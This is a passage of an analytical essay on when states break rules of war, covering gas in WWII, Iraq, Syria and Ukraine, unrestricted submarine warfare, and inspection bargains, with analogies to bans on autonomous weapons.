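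Britain's record in 1940 looks like restraint only because Germany never invaded, and we can't know whether Churchill would have given the order to use gas. British leaders were preparing to break the rule against gas even though German bombers could have retaliated by dropping it on London, though they had reduced the harm such an attack would do by issuing tens of millions of gas masks.

Churchill was still willing to use gas when the war was going better for Britain. In May 1942 he announced that Britain would gas German cities if Germany used gas against the Soviet Union. In a later memo, quoted in Trench Art's *Lessons From the Deadliest Chemical War That Didn’t Happen*, he told his chief military assistant that it was "absurd to consider morality on this topic". In July 1944, with German flying bombs hitting London, he asked his service chiefs to study gas attacks on Germany. He gave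 way when they advised that gas would not decide the war and that Germany would retaliate.

Germany had the better weapon, because its chemists had discovered the nerve agents tabun and sarin and the Allies had no nerve agents. By 1945 its factories had produced about 12,000 tonnes of tabun. Otto Ambros, a director of the chemical firm I.G. Farben, testified to the Nuernberg Military Tribunal about a conference with Hitler on 15 May 1943. By his account, he reported that production of most gases met less than half of the General Staff's requirements. Hitler asked what the other side was doing, and said that Germany had a monopoly on tabun. Ambros replied that tabun was probably known abroad, and that other countries could soon make far more of it than Germany could.

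Ambros was a defendant, so he had good reason to present himself as the man who prevented gas warfare. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, told a similar story in his memoirs and had the same motive. If their accounts are roughly right, Germany was deterred partly by an Allied capability that did not exist.

The Normandy landings of June 1944 gave Germany its best opportunity to use gas. Omar Bradley, who commanded the American ground forces there, later wrote that even a little persistent gas on Omaha Beach might have made the Allies lose their foothold. Germany then still had cities to lose and some hope of a negotiated peace.

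By spring 1945 it had neither. In March Hitler ordered the destruction of Germany's own bridges and industry, so fear for German cities can hardly have kept him from using gas. Ambros named Joseph Goebbels, Martin Bormann and Robert Ley as leading Nazis who favoured gas. Speer wrote that Hitler had raised the idea of gassing the Soviet army in autumn 1944 and dropped it when nobody at the meeting agreed. By the end Germany lacked fuel, Allied aircraft controlled the sky, and the fighting was among German civilians, so gas could not have saved the regime, though it could still have killed a great many people.

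One large release was accidental. In December 1943 German bombers hit the Italian port of Bari and sank an American ship with a secret cargo of mustard gas, kept in case Germany used gas first. The gas injured more than 600 people, at least 83 of whom died. The Allied command knew what the ship had carried and did not retaliate. Officers who did not know about the cargo could easily have blamed the burns on a German gas attack.

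### Iraq's wars with Iran and the coalition

Iraq invaded Iran in 1980, but by the summer of 1982 Iran had recovered most of its territory and crossed into Iraq. Iraqi forces began using mustard gas against massed Iranian infantry in 1983, and in 1984 they became the first army to use a nerve agent in battle. Both countries were parties to the Geneva Protocol, and Iran had no gas to retaliate with.

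United Nations experts confirmed the use of mustard gas and tabun in March 1984. The Security Council condemned the use of gas but did not name Iraq as the user for two more years, and it never imposed sanctions on Iraq for it. As with Italy, the outside powers that could have punished the violator needed it for another purpose. The United States, the Soviet Union and most Arab governments did not want Iran to win the war.

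Iraq first admitted using gas in 1988, when it claimed a right to defend its territory. By then it was on the offensive, and that April it used nerve gas to retake the Faw peninsula. A month earlier, its aircraft had killed several thousand Kurdish civilians with gas in the town of Halabja. Iraq had first used gas as an emergency defence, but it became a routine weapon, presumably because it worked and had few consequences for Iraq.

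In January 1991 an American-led coalition attacked Iraq to drive it out of Kuwait. Iraq had thousands of filled chemical munitions and more recent experience with gas than any other army. It lost badly in six weeks and used no gas on the coalition. George H. W. Bush had warned Saddam Hussein in a letter that Iraq would face severe retaliation if it used chemical weapons. American officials had effectively ruled out a nuclear response, according to Price and Tannenwald, but Saddam could not be sure of that. The coalition could also have marched on Baghdad and removed him. Gas was less attractive, among other things, because coalition troops had protective suits, Iraqi transport had been bombed and the ground war lasted only about a hundred hours.

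Iraq's conduct after the war suggests that the threat mattered. In March 1991, days after the ceasefire, Shia rebels seized several Iraqi cities. Iraqi helicopters dropped sarin bombs near Karbala, according to the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for Iraq's weapons after the 2003 invasion. Saddam had gas and was in serious trouble in both the war and the uprising, but the rebels, unlike the coalition, could not retaliate.

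### Syria before and after it joined the ban

Syria's civil war began in 2011, and the first reports of small gas attacks came in late 2012, when the government was losing ground. On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying sarin hit Ghouta, a group of rebel-held suburbs of Damascus, and killed between several hundred and 1,400 people. A United Nations commission later concluded that the attackers probably had access to the Syrian army's stockpile. The government denied responsibility.

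The United States threatened air strikes. Syria then joined the Chemical Weapons Convention under a deal between the United States and Russia. This 1993 treaty bans making and holding chemical weapons as well as using them. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. Price (2013), in *The World's Red Line*, pointed out that the gas attack had moved foreign governments to act when more than 100,000 earlier casualties had not.

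The restraint did not last, and from 2014 Syrian helicopters dropped barrels of chlorine, an industrial chemical that Syria could lawfully keep for treating water. International investigators also held the government responsible for a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017 and a chlorine attack on Douma a year later. By then the government was winning with Russian help, and it used gas at Douma to break one of the last rebel holdouts near the capital.

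The United States fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base after the Khan Shaykhun attack and struck again, with Britain and France, after Douma. Confirmed chemical attacks became rare after that, although the government had fewer rebels left to fight. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the inspectorate that oversees the Convention, suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. International courts never tried Saddam or Bashar al-Assad for gas attacks, as EuropeNow's *Holding Their Breath* (2024) notes, though in 2010 Iraq hanged the general responsible for Halabja.

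Inspectors suspected for years that Syria's declaration was incomplete, but they could prove little while Assad was in power. He fell in December 2024. In May 2026 the OPCW reported that its staff and Syria's interim authorities had uncovered a cache of undeclared chemical weapons (Arab News, *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*, 2026). A much weaker state had therefore hidden weapons through a decade of international inspection. Syria has since destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such work since 2014 (Al-Monitor, *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge*, 2026). The new government has also handed over about 100,000 documents on the old programme, according to the Syrian state news agency (Jeles, *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime's chemical program*, 2026).

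### Tear gas in Ukraine

The Convention also bans tear gas as a method of warfare, although police may use it. In November 2024 the OPCW (2024) reported that two laboratories had independently found the tear gas CS in a grenade and soil from a Ukrainian trench. According to The Moscow Times (2024), this was the first confirmed use of a riot-control gas in areas of active fighting in Ukraine. A second OPCW report (2025) linked CS to three incidents in October 2024. The laboratories could identify the chemical but not who had dropped it, and the OPCW blamed neither side.

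Ukraine then ran its own investigation of the trench incident, with OPCW assistance, and sent its report to all 193 member states in November 2026. It is the first investigation to link the gas to Russian forces, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026). The evidence includes a video from a pro-Russian Telegram channel that shows a tear-gas grenade falling on Ukrainian troops. *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that Russia's envoy called the post a fabrication. The OPCW, however, found that Ukraine's handling of evidence met its standards.

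Ukraine says Russia has carried out more than 14,000 attacks with tear gas or other toxic chemicals since 2022. Western intelligence services believe that Russian troops use the gas to drive soldiers out of trenches and then shoot them in the open, according to the Reuters account in Dunya News' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (2026). If the count is even roughly right, there were too many attacks for a few undisciplined units to have carried out. Russia denies the charge and accuses Ukraine of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, in January and April 2026. The United States had accused Russia of using it in 2024.

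Officials from 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop. The incidents that the OPCW examined took place in autumn 2024, when Russia was advancing, so desperation does not explain them well. Ukraine could easily make tear gas, but using it in response would do Ukraine little good and might lose it some of the foreign support it depends on.

### Why armies held back

| Side with gas | How its war was going | Could the enemy reply with gas? | Did it use gas? |
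|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1915 | Deadlocked | Only after five months | Yes |
| Italy in Ethiopia, 1935–36 | Winning, after a setback | No | Yes |
| Japan in China, from 1937 | Mostly winning | No | Yes |
| Britain, 1940 | Facing invasion | Yes | Planned to, but no invasion came |
| Japan against the United States, 1942–45 | Losing from 1943 | Yes | Only in isolated incidents |
| Germany, 1943–45 | Losing | Yes | No |
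| United States against Japan, 1945 | Winning | Barely | No |
| Iraq against Iran, 1983–88 | On the defensive until 1988 | No | Yes |
| Iraq against the coalition, 1991 | Losing | Yes | No |
| Iraq against rebels, March 1991 | Fighting for survival | No | Yes |
| Syria, 2012–18 | Losing ground, later winning | No | Yes |
| Russia in Ukraine, autumn 2024 | Advancing | Yes, with tear gas | Tear gas, according to Ukraine |

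Fear of retaliation fits most of these cases, but it does not explain American restraint in 1945. Price and Tannenwald point out that gas would have been very effective against Japanese troops in caves and tunnels, and that Japan could not have replied in kind. (Japan could still have used more gas on the Chinese.) They also cite other wars, including Korea, Vietnam and the Soviet war in Afghanistan, in which one side refrained from using gas without facing such a threat. Vietnam is a doubtful example, since American forces used thousands of tonnes of tear gas there.

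Fear of retaliation also does not explain why gas deterred more than bombs did. Britain and Germany bombed each other's cities although each knew the other would reply. Price and Tannenwald argue that decades of moral condemnation had set gas apart. The economist Thomas Schelling offered the simpler explanation that both sides can recognise "no gas" as a line, whereas "some gas" leaves them arguing about how much. That line is weakest for tear gas, and the use of tear gas in Ukraine is testing it.

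Price's account of the taboo is best at explaining how violators behave. Germany defended gas openly in 1915, whereas Italy, Iraq and Syria denied using it or claimed special circumstances. Price (2013) argued after Ghouta that such denials reinforce the taboo, because governments that make them concede that no respectable state uses gas. Syria's later attacks show that a government can concede this and keep using gas. The taboo also had limited influence on soldiers in the Pacific. *Military Attitudes on the Chemical Weapons Taboo* (2024) analyses a 1944 survey of American enlisted men in Hawaii, of whom 24% favoured using gas first against Japan and another 67% favoured it only in retaliation. In May 1945 their most senior general, George Marshall, suggested using gas against Japanese holdouts. Dolan (2013), in *Unthinkable and Tragic*, uses Marshall's case to argue that a taboo can lose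 its influence on a person when it conflicts with other norms. For Marshall, one of these may have been saving American lives.

Price and Tannenwald also argue that the taboo protected "civilised" nations more than others. Italy told the League that Ethiopia did not deserve to be counted among them, and in 1988 Iraq's foreign minister told Europeans, "You are living on a civilized continent." But most of the people who were not considered civilised also had no gas, so fear of retaliation would explain the same pattern. Germany's war with the Soviet Union helps to distinguish the two explanations. The Nazis considered Soviet people subhuman and let millions of prisoners die, but apart from disputed reports from Crimea in 1942, they did not use gas in battle there. Britain had promised to retaliate if they did, and contempt for the victim was evidently not enough to outweigh that threat.

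Low military value is a good explanation for restraint between armies with masks, since soldiers can defend themselves against gas better than against most weapons. It doesn't explain why the Americans held back in the Pacific or the Germans in Normandy, where gas might have been very useful. Unreadiness helps explain German restraint early in the war. Legro (2000), in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?*, writes that many of Germany's newest agents were not in deliverable form when the fighting began, and that early victories and shortages of raw materials then made gas a lower priority. But armies may have been unready because they disliked gas or thought it illegitimate, as Price and Tannenwald argue. Unreadiness also can't explain Iraq's restraint in 1991, when it was fully prepared to use gas.

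A leader's own views explain less about the use of gas than one might expect. British mustard gas temporarily blinded Hitler in 1918, and historians have suggested that this put him off the weapon, according to the University of Texas' *The Military Conflict*. But it is hard to believe he had a general horror of gas, given the murder of more than a million people at Auschwitz. Churchill wanted to use gas, but his military chiefs talked him out of it. Saddam used it in 1988, held back in February 1991 and used it again that March. Roosevelt is a better example of a leader whose views could have mattered. He promised in 1943 that the United States would never use gas first, but he died before the fighting on Okinawa ended and Marshall suggested using gas.

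### What losing changed

Governments often first used gas when they were in trouble on the battlefield, as Italy did in Ethiopia and Iraq did against Iran. But Iraq and Syria kept using it after their fortunes improved, so a victim could not expect the attacker to obey the rule again once the emergency had passed.

Japan, Germany and Iraq did not use lethal gas on a large scale against enemies who could retaliate, even when they were losing. Saddam's restraint is the easiest to explain. He was losing Kuwait but could still keep his country and his life, and he might have lost both if he had used gas on the coalition. In the repeated game, his d was still fairly high. Hitler's was close to zero by April 1945, so the threat of retaliation should no longer have restrained him. He may have held back because T had fallen too, as his forces could no longer turn gas into a victory.

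Assad's fall may be a similar case. His army had kept some chemical weapons hidden, but there is no confirmed report that it used gas during its collapse, which took less than two weeks. The weapons may not have been usable, there was hardly a front left to defend, and Assad had a safe refuge in Moscow.

This is only partly reassuring for AI. To use gas, an army needs suitable weather as well as fuel and aircraft or shells, which run short as it collapses. But if its drones already carry software to attack without human approval, it can switch that software on for as long as it has drones left. Britain in 1940 is the more worrying precedent. It was losing, but it still had aircraft and gas, its leaders were prepared to use gas first, and doing so might have helped it defeat an invasion on the beaches.

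## Submarine warfare in the two world wars

Unlike the ban on gas, which took the same weapon away from both sides, the rules on attacking merchant ships hurt one side much more than the other. The weaker navy relied most on submarines, and the rules had been written for surface ships. Germany broke the rules in both world wars. The United States went to war in 1917 largely because of Germany's submarine attacks on merchant ships, yet it ordered the same kind of attacks against Japan on the day Japan bombed Pearl Harbor.

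### The prize rules

Under the prize rules, a warship first had to stop and search a merchant ship. If the ship belonged to the enemy, or was a neutral carrying war goods to the enemy, the warship could capture it and send it to port, where a court decided its fate. The warship could sink it only in exceptional cases, and only after bringing the passengers and crew to safety. Lifeboats on the open sea did not normally count as safety.

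A cruiser could stop a merchant ship at little risk, but a submarine had to surface to do so, giving up its main advantage, concealment. The merchant ship could then sink it by ramming it or with a single gun, and could radio its position to nearby warships. A submarine also had no spare sailors to take a captured ship to port and no room for the crew of a ship it sank.

Britain could follow the rules more easily because its surface fleet could stop ships bound for Germany without sinking them. It still stretched the law, for example by treating food as contraband. The German health office later attributed 730,000 deaths to the blockade, according to Holger Herwig's *Total Rhetoric, Limited War*.

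### From the first campaign to the Sussex pledge

In November 1914 Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who had built the German fleet, told an American reporter that Britain wanted to starve Germany and that "we can play the same game". On 4 February 1915 Germany declared the waters around the British Isles a war zone, where its submarines would sink enemy merchant ships without warning. The United States warned Germany within a week about the risk to American ships and lives.

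In May 1915 a German submarine sank the liner *Lusitania*, killing nearly 1,200 people, including 128 Americans. Another sank the liner *Arabic* in August, killing about forty people, according to 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the war. Germany then restricted its attacks to avoid a break with the United States. It had an average of only 48 submarines that year, so it gave up less by restricting them than it would have later.

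The German navy tried a harsher campaign again in early 1916. In March a submarine torpedoed the *Sussex*, a Channel ferry with Americans on board, and President Woodrow Wilson threatened to break off relations. On 4 May Germany made the Sussex pledge, a promise to follow the prize rules. In *Memorandum on the New Orders to Submarines*, the American secretary of state, Robert Lansing, compared the new orders with the old to see what Germany had conceded. The new orders extended the prize rules to enemy freighters in the war zone around Britain, which the old orders had excluded.

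In the same note, reproduced in *Germany's Response to U.S. Ultimatum Regarding Unrestricted U-Boat Warfare* (1916), Germany complained that such restrictions necessarily helped its enemies. It also made its assurances conditional: unless the United States made Britain respect neutral trade in its blockade, Germany would be free to act as it liked, according to a newspaper report from the time, *German-American Relations* (Papers Past). The State Department's Office of the Historian writes that Washington replied on 8 May that it accepted the assurances "as unconditional", so the two governments had never agreed on what Germany had promised.

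The pledge lasted almost nine months. Britain could not have enforced it by retaliating in kind, because Germany had little merchant shipping left at sea to sink. The pledge depended on how much harm German leaders thought the United States could do before the war ended.

### Holtzendorff's forecast

Admiral Henning von Holtzendorff (1916), the head of the German naval staff, argued that submarines free of the prize rules would force Britain to ask for peace within five months, before the harvest of 1917. In a memorandum of 22 December 1916 to Field Marshal Paul von Hindenburg, who led the army, he estimated that 10.75 million tons of shipping supplied Britain. He expected the submarines to sink 600,000 tons a month, or 3 million in five months, and to frighten away two fifths of the neutral shipping, another 1.2 million tons. Britain would then have lost 39% of the shipping that supplied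 it.

German submarines had been sinking about 400,000 tons a month under the prize rules. At that rate, Britain would lose only about 18% of its shipping in five months, which Holtzendorff thought it could survive. The rules had therefore made the submarine less effective but far from useless. By his figures, more than half of the extra damage from dropping them would come from neutral ships being frightened into staying in port. He wanted the campaign to start as soon as Germany announced it, so that Britain and the neutrals would have no time to prepare.

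Holtzendorff thought the campaign might bring the United States into the war and advised accepting the risk. He argued that American troops could not cross the Atlantic in large numbers without ships, and that American money could not replace the ships that were sunk. In terms of the repeated game, he expected the war to end before the United States could effectively punish Germany.

The Kaiser and his advisers approved unrestricted submarine warfare on 9 January 1917. Germany told the United States on 31 January that the campaign would begin the next day. Wilson broke off relations on 3 February. Congress declared war on 6 April, after submarines had sunk several American ships and Britain had exposed a German offer of an alliance to Mexico.

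Holtzendorff was right about the sinkings and wrong about nearly everything that was supposed to follow from them, as Herwig's figures show.

| | Holtzendorff's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sinkings, first four months | 600,000 tons a month | 629,862 tons a month |
| Sinkings, next two months | 500,000 tons a month | 506,069 tons a month |
| Convoys | Easy targets for submarines | 393 of 95,000 ships lost crossing the Atlantic |
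| American troops | Too few ships to bring many | 225,000 in France by the end of 1917, and 10,000 arriving a day by summer 1918 |
| Britain | Asks for peace by August 1917 | Keeps fighting |

In April 1917 the forecast still looked plausible. The head of the Royal Navy, Admiral Sir John Jellicoe, told a visiting American admiral that Germany would win unless the losses stopped, and that he saw no way to stop them. Convoys, in which warships escorted groups of merchant ships, became common only that summer.

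Germany's larger mistake was to assume that Britain's economy could not adapt to shortages. Britain ploughed up grassland, mixed other grains into its bread and gave food priority on the ships it had. Four ships could carry the 15,000 tons of grain it needed each day. American credit paid for imports. Germany also had too few submarines. It needed 222 according to a German study in 1914, but in 1917 an average of only 32 were on patrol around Britain and in the Atlantic at any time.

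Holtzendorff had also planned to sabotage German ships held in American ports, but the United States seized and repaired them. Eighteen of the largest carried almost half of the 962,000 soldiers that the US Navy escorted to France.

### Desperation or hope

German leaders sounded desperate. Holtzendorff wrote that a war lasting beyond August 1917 would exhaust everyone and end in a way "fatal for us". He thought this was probably Germany's last opportunity. The day before the decision, Hindenburg said that things could not get worse. Many supporters of the campaign doubted that Germany could survive another winter of war.

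But Germany was not losing on the battlefield. Its armies held Belgium, Poland and much of northern France, and they had just taken Bucharest. The navy had also wanted this campaign long before the food crisis of that winter. Admiral Reinhard Scheer's memoirs, which War Times Journal reproduces, contain a forecast that seems to date from early 1916. It put monthly sinkings at 480,000 tons around Britain, 125,000 in the Mediterranean and about 27,000 from mines, slightly more in total than Holtzendorff's later figure. Holtzendorff also sent the government a long list of territorial war aims at about the time of his memorandum, which suggests that he wanted more than to avoid defeat.

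The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, had resisted the submarine campaign because he feared it would bring the United States into the war. When he gave in, he called submarines Germany's "last card" but also thought they had a good chance of success. Fear of a long war made German leaders willing to accept an American enemy, and the navy's figures persuaded them that they would win before American entry made a difference. Because they thought the odds were good, they were not gambling for resurrection. A side that expects time to favour its enemy may break a rule well before it starts to lose, especially if its experts promise a quick victory.

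Germany's fear that time was against it was partly mistaken. The Russian tsar fell in March 1917, within two months of the start of the submarine campaign. If Germany had waited, it might have faced a collapsing Russia without also fighting the United States.

### The London Protocol

After the First World War, governments tried to apply the old rules to submarines. A treaty signed at Washington in 1922 would have let states try captains who broke the rules as if they were pirates, but it never came into force because France refused to ratify it. The London naval treaty of 1930, which also limited fleet sizes, kept the rules and dropped the criminal penalties. That treaty was due to expire at the end of 1936, so governments restated its submarine rules in the separate London Protocol of 6 November 1936. The protocol now has 53 parties, according to lagen.nu's *Procès-verbal on Submarine Warfare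 of the Treaty of London, 1936* (1936).

Germany joined willingly. Its representatives had told Britain in June 1935 that they would accept the rules "irrespective of whether they are adhered to by all other Powers", according to the naval minister's statement in Hansard (1935), the record of the British parliament. Germany gave up little by promising this then, since it was only starting to rebuild its submarine force and wanted British consent to a larger navy.

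When war began in September 1939, Hitler ordered his submarines to obey the Protocol because he hoped to avoid a long fight with Britain and any fight with the United States. On the first evening of the war with Britain, Fritz-Julius Lemp, captain of the submarine *U-30*, torpedoed the British liner *Athenia* without warning and killed 112 people. He claimed to have mistaken it for an armed cruiser. Germany denied that any of its submarines was responsible, and after Lemp returned and told the navy the truth, Hitler had it keep up the denial, according to TracesOfWar's *Verdict Erich Raeder*.

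Britain assumed the sinking was German policy. It armed merchant ships, told them to report submarines by radio, and announced on 1 October that it had ordered them to ram submarines where possible. German officers cited these measures when they asked for more freedom to attack. In late September a German staff officer proposed giving captains "silent approval" to sink darkened ships in areas where only British vessels sailed, provided they wrote in their logs that they had mistaken the ships for warships. Karl Dönitz, who commanded the submarines, later testified that the navy never sent such an order, though one of his biographers believes the practice was navy policy.

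Legro writes that by October 1939 German submarines were attacking British merchant ships largely without restriction. In December Dönitz ordered his captains not to rescue survivors (quoted in Nuremberg.media's *Court Presented With Order Banning U Boats to Save Sunken Ship Crews*, 2021). In 1940 Germany declared zones around Britain in which any ship was a target, whatever its flag or cargo. Germany began to drop the rules just after conquering Poland, so it was not acting out of desperation this time, but it was again much the weaker power at sea.

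The United States abandoned the rules much faster. At 5:52 p.m. Washington time on 7 December 1941, about four and a half hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor, Admiral Harold Stark ordered unrestricted air and submarine warfare against Japan. HistoryNet's *Execute Against Japan*, a review of a book by the American submarine officer Joel Holwitt, points out that the order reversed a long American commitment to the freedom of civilian ships at sea. According to StrategyPage's *Book Review*, Holwitt shows that the navy had planned for this kind of warfare before the attack, so the order was not simply an angry response to it.

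The United States was far stronger than Japan overall, but Japan controlled the western Pacific, and submarines were almost the only American ships that could reach its trade there. Japan depended on imported oil, ore and food. American submarines sank 1,750 merchant ships and 52 submarines were lost, according to Papers Past's *Unrestricted Warfare*, in which the submarines' wartime commander cited Japanese figures for the sinkings. Japan could do much less damage to American trade and did not try very hard. The German naval attaché in Tokyo told his interrogators that Berlin repeatedly instructed him to urge the Japanese to attack American merchant shipping (WW2DB, *Interrogation Nav 70, Vice Admiral Paul Wenneker*, 1945).

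### The judgment on Dönitz

After the war, the Allies tried Dönitz at Nuremberg on charges that included breaking the Protocol. His lawyer sent written questions to Admiral Chester Nimitz, who had commanded the American Pacific Fleet. According to Citizendium's *Karl Doenitz*, the lawyer said he wanted to show that the Americans had understood the rules as the Germans had, and that German conduct was therefore legal.

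In the judgment, reproduced by PHDN, the judges held that Dönitz had broken the Protocol by having neutral ships sunk without warning in the German zones and by forbidding rescues. Dönitz argued that aircraft had made rescue too dangerous, but the judges replied that a captain who could not rescue a crew had to let the ship go. They declined to convict him for attacks on armed British merchant ships, because these ships formed part of the navy's warning network and had orders to ram.

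The judges then decided not to base any of Dönitz's ten-year sentence on these breaches. Their reasons included a British order of May 1940 to sink all ships at night in the Skagerrak, the strait between Norway and Denmark, and Nimitz's answer that the United States had waged unrestricted submarine warfare from its first day in the war. The judges had upheld the rule, but a future commander could reasonably conclude that nobody would punish him for a breach that the winners had also committed.

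### Legro's argument from culture

Legro blames the failure of the submarine rules on military culture, meaning each service's settled beliefs about the right way to fight. These beliefs also shape how a service responds to accidents. A service that likes a forbidden weapon will tend to treat an enemy's mistake as a reason to use it, while one that dislikes the weapon will look for innocent explanations.

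His best evidence is a set of incidents at sea. Dönitz had trained his crews to attack trade aggressively, and they needed written instructions on the prize rules just before the war. The *Athenia* was lit and sailing a straight course on a clear evening, so Lemp should not easily have misidentified it. British admirals cared most about battleships and thought of submarines mainly as scouts that might sometimes attack warships. The first ship a British submarine sank in the war was another British submarine, the *Oxley*. In December 1939 the British submarine *Salmon* found the German liner *Bremen* within easy range, surfaced and ordered it to stop, but a German aircraft forced the submarine to dive.

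Legro finds the same pattern in bombing. In May 1940 British bombers hit the German city of Mönchengladbach, and Germany, whose air force existed mainly to support the army, did not retaliate. In August, twelve German bombers missed their targets and hit London. Britain's air force had long believed in bombing an enemy's homeland, and Churchill, who had been asking about a raid on Berlin since July, sent bombers there the next day. Both sides ignored provocations involving gas, which neither army liked. When Polish troops used mustard gas to defend a bridge in 1939, the Germans decided that the Polish high command had not ordered it.

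Legro reports that culture predicts the outcome in all seven such cases. The best of three rival theories, that all armed forces favour escalation, is right in three. But he chose and scored the cases himself, and they concern accidents, whereas governments dropped the submarine rules mainly by deliberate choice.

Some of the evidence also supports other explanations. The captain of the *Salmon* wrote that he had considered himself bound by the rules of international law, which the navy had stressed to its captains when the war began. Britain also had little need to break them, because its surface ships had already driven most German trade from the sea. Legro replies that the British navy also neglected submarines when planning for war with Japan, an island nation that submarines could have blockaded. Even so, Britain dropped the rules in the Skagerrak in spring 1940, when German ships were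 carrying troops and supplies to Norway.

The United States is a harder case for Legro's theory. He notes that its navy had paid little attention to submarines between the wars, so the theory should predict restraint, but the navy abandoned the rules within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. Culture seems to explain how a service handles an ambiguous incident better than it explains what a government does once it expects a large advantage from a forbidden method.

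### Rules that cost one side more

The formula for repeated restraint shows why an uneven rule is fragile. The prize rules let Britain keep blockading Germany but prevented Germany from fully blockading Britain, so R, the payoff when both sides keep the rule, was lower for Germany than for Britain. In the earlier example, with T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, a side kept the rule if its d was at least 0.5. If R falls to 1.5, that threshold rises to 0.875. If R falls to 1, keeping the rule is no better for that side than a war without it, so threatening to end the rule cannot deter a breach.

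This is why outside pressure mattered so much in 1915 and 1916, and why the pledge collapsed once German leaders discounted that pressure. Germany had asked for a broader bargain, in which it would restrain its submarines if Britain loosened its blockade, but the United States did not deliver one. In the 1930s, Britain considered a similar trade, giving up the naval blockade in exchange for limits on bombing. A bargain that limits a different weapon on each side is harder to negotiate, but it gives both sides something to lose if it fails.

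A rule that a person must approve every attack could be just as uneven. A side with secure radio links and many trained operators can follow it easily. Following it is much harder for a side whose links the enemy is jamming, much as stopping a ship was more dangerous for a submarine than for a cruiser. If that side also has fewer soldiers and aircraft, and relies on autonomous weapons to make up the difference, it will have a strong reason to break the rule even before it starts to lose.

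Submarine warfare is a poor precedent for autonomous weapons if they turn out to favour the stronger side, with its larger factories and better software. A ban would then protect the weaker side, and the stronger side would be more tempted to break it, as the United States was in 1941. If both sides would gain about equally from the weapons and suffer equally from the other's use of them, poison gas is the closer comparison and a ban is more likely to survive.

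Germany dropped the rules in stages, first for darkened ships and later for whole zones, and its officers could defend each exception on military grounds. A ban on autonomous attacks might begin with a similar exception for drones that lose contact with their operators. A military that wanted to escape the ban could then attack autonomously wherever the enemy was jamming its signals, which in a major war might be most of the front.

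## Arms limits and inspections between unequal states

A limit on what weapons a state may own is harder to check than a limit on how it uses them. Sailors on a torpedoed ship know at once that an enemy has attacked them, but a government can break an ownership limit in peacetime, inside a building no foreigner enters, years before it uses the weapon. To check, its rival can rely on spies and satellites or ask to send inspectors.

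Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that inspections thorough enough to show that a state is not cheating may also show its enemies how to attack it. They call this the transparency–security trade-off and think it explains much of why states so rarely agree to limit arms, even though both sides would save money by doing so.

### What inspectors see

In one model, a state could secretly build a new weapon. Its rival could respond by attacking or arming too, or the two could agree that the first state will stay unarmed in exchange for concessions.

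Suppose, for illustration, that the things in dispute are worth 100 in total. In a war today, the rival could expect to get 70 and the first state 20, and the fighting would destroy the other 10. With the new weapon, the first state could expect 80. Each year, a secret attempt to build it costs 1 and has a one in ten chance of succeeding. Both sides care about the future almost as much as the present. A year of cheating is then worth about 0.1 × (80 − 20) − 1 = 5 to the first state.

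The rival can reward compliance with at most the 10 that a war would destroy, since at any higher price it would rather fight. The first state loses this reward if its attempt succeeds, because everyone can see the finished weapon, or if the attempt fails and the rival notices. If q is the rival's chance of noticing a failed attempt, compliance pays when

(0.1 + 0.9q) × 10 ≥ 5

so q must be at least about 0.44. If spies and satellites can manage that, the two states need no inspectors, and Coe and Vaynman call the result a closed deal. If spies and satellites reach only 0.2, the first state has to open its doors.

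But inspectors also learn where the air defences are, how many soldiers guard a site and perhaps which officers are unhappy, and this improves the rival's prospects in a war. The first state can always expel the inspectors and race for the weapon, an option worth 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 20 − 1 = 25. It will not accept less than that, so a deal leaves at most 75 for the rival. If inspections raise q to 0.5 and the rival's war prospects from 70 to 73, a deal is still possible. If they raise those prospects to 80, the rival would rather attack, and the first state, foreseeing this, refuses inspections. Halving the inspectors' access might lower the rival's prospects to 75, which still allows a deal, but if it also halved the gain in detection, q would be only 0.35.

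The model implies that a deal would always be possible, however tempting the weapon, if inspections revealed no militarily useful information, because the first state could then let inspectors go anywhere at any time without losing anything.

Large things that take years to build, such as warships, are the easiest to check from outside. Small things that resemble civilian goods, or that sit beside other secrets, need more intrusive inspection. For example, checking a ban on making bomb material involves a few big plants, while checking a ban on turning that material into bombs could require searches of many military bases.

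The model applies to strong and weak states alike, but weak states usually have more to fear from inspections because a stronger rival can do more with what inspectors learn. An inspector who learned where Saddam Hussein slept could tell a government with cruise missiles, whereas Iraq could have done little with the same information about an American president. A weak army may also depend on hiding or exaggerating its forces, which an accurate count would expose.

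Strong states can have the same worry if they are weaker than they look. In the early 1930s Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces partly because its stocks of war material were so low. Coe and Vaynman quote the First Lord of the Admiralty on the "bareness of the cupboard". British ministers feared that if France saw how little Britain had, France would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

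### The Washington naval ratios

Five powers agreed to unequal limits on their battleships at Washington in February 1922. The United States and Britain could each keep 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. They also agreed to stop building battleships for ten years, with a few exceptions.

Japan had asked for 70% of the American figure and got 60%. Its naval planners believed that an attacking fleet needed to be 1.5 times as strong as the defender's. The American fleet would be 1.43 times as strong as Japan's at 70%, and 1.67 times at 60%. American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic telegrams during the conference, so the American delegation knew that Tokyo would settle for 60% if pressed.

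In return, the United States promised not to build new fortifications or naval bases in the Philippines and Guam, and Britain promised the same for Hong Kong. Japan accepted similar limits on several of its own islands. Without strong bases nearby, the American fleet would have had great difficulty fighting in Japanese waters, whatever its size. Japan also kept the *Mutsu*, a new battleship the Americans had wanted it to scrap, and escaped a building race it could not afford. It was then spending about a third of its national budget on the navy.

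The treaty did not provide for inspectors. Coe and Vaynman treat it as their main example of a closed deal, because a battleship took years to build and was nearly impossible to hide. The British Admiralty thought inspection was "clearly unnecessary" for checking the number of ships or the size of their guns.

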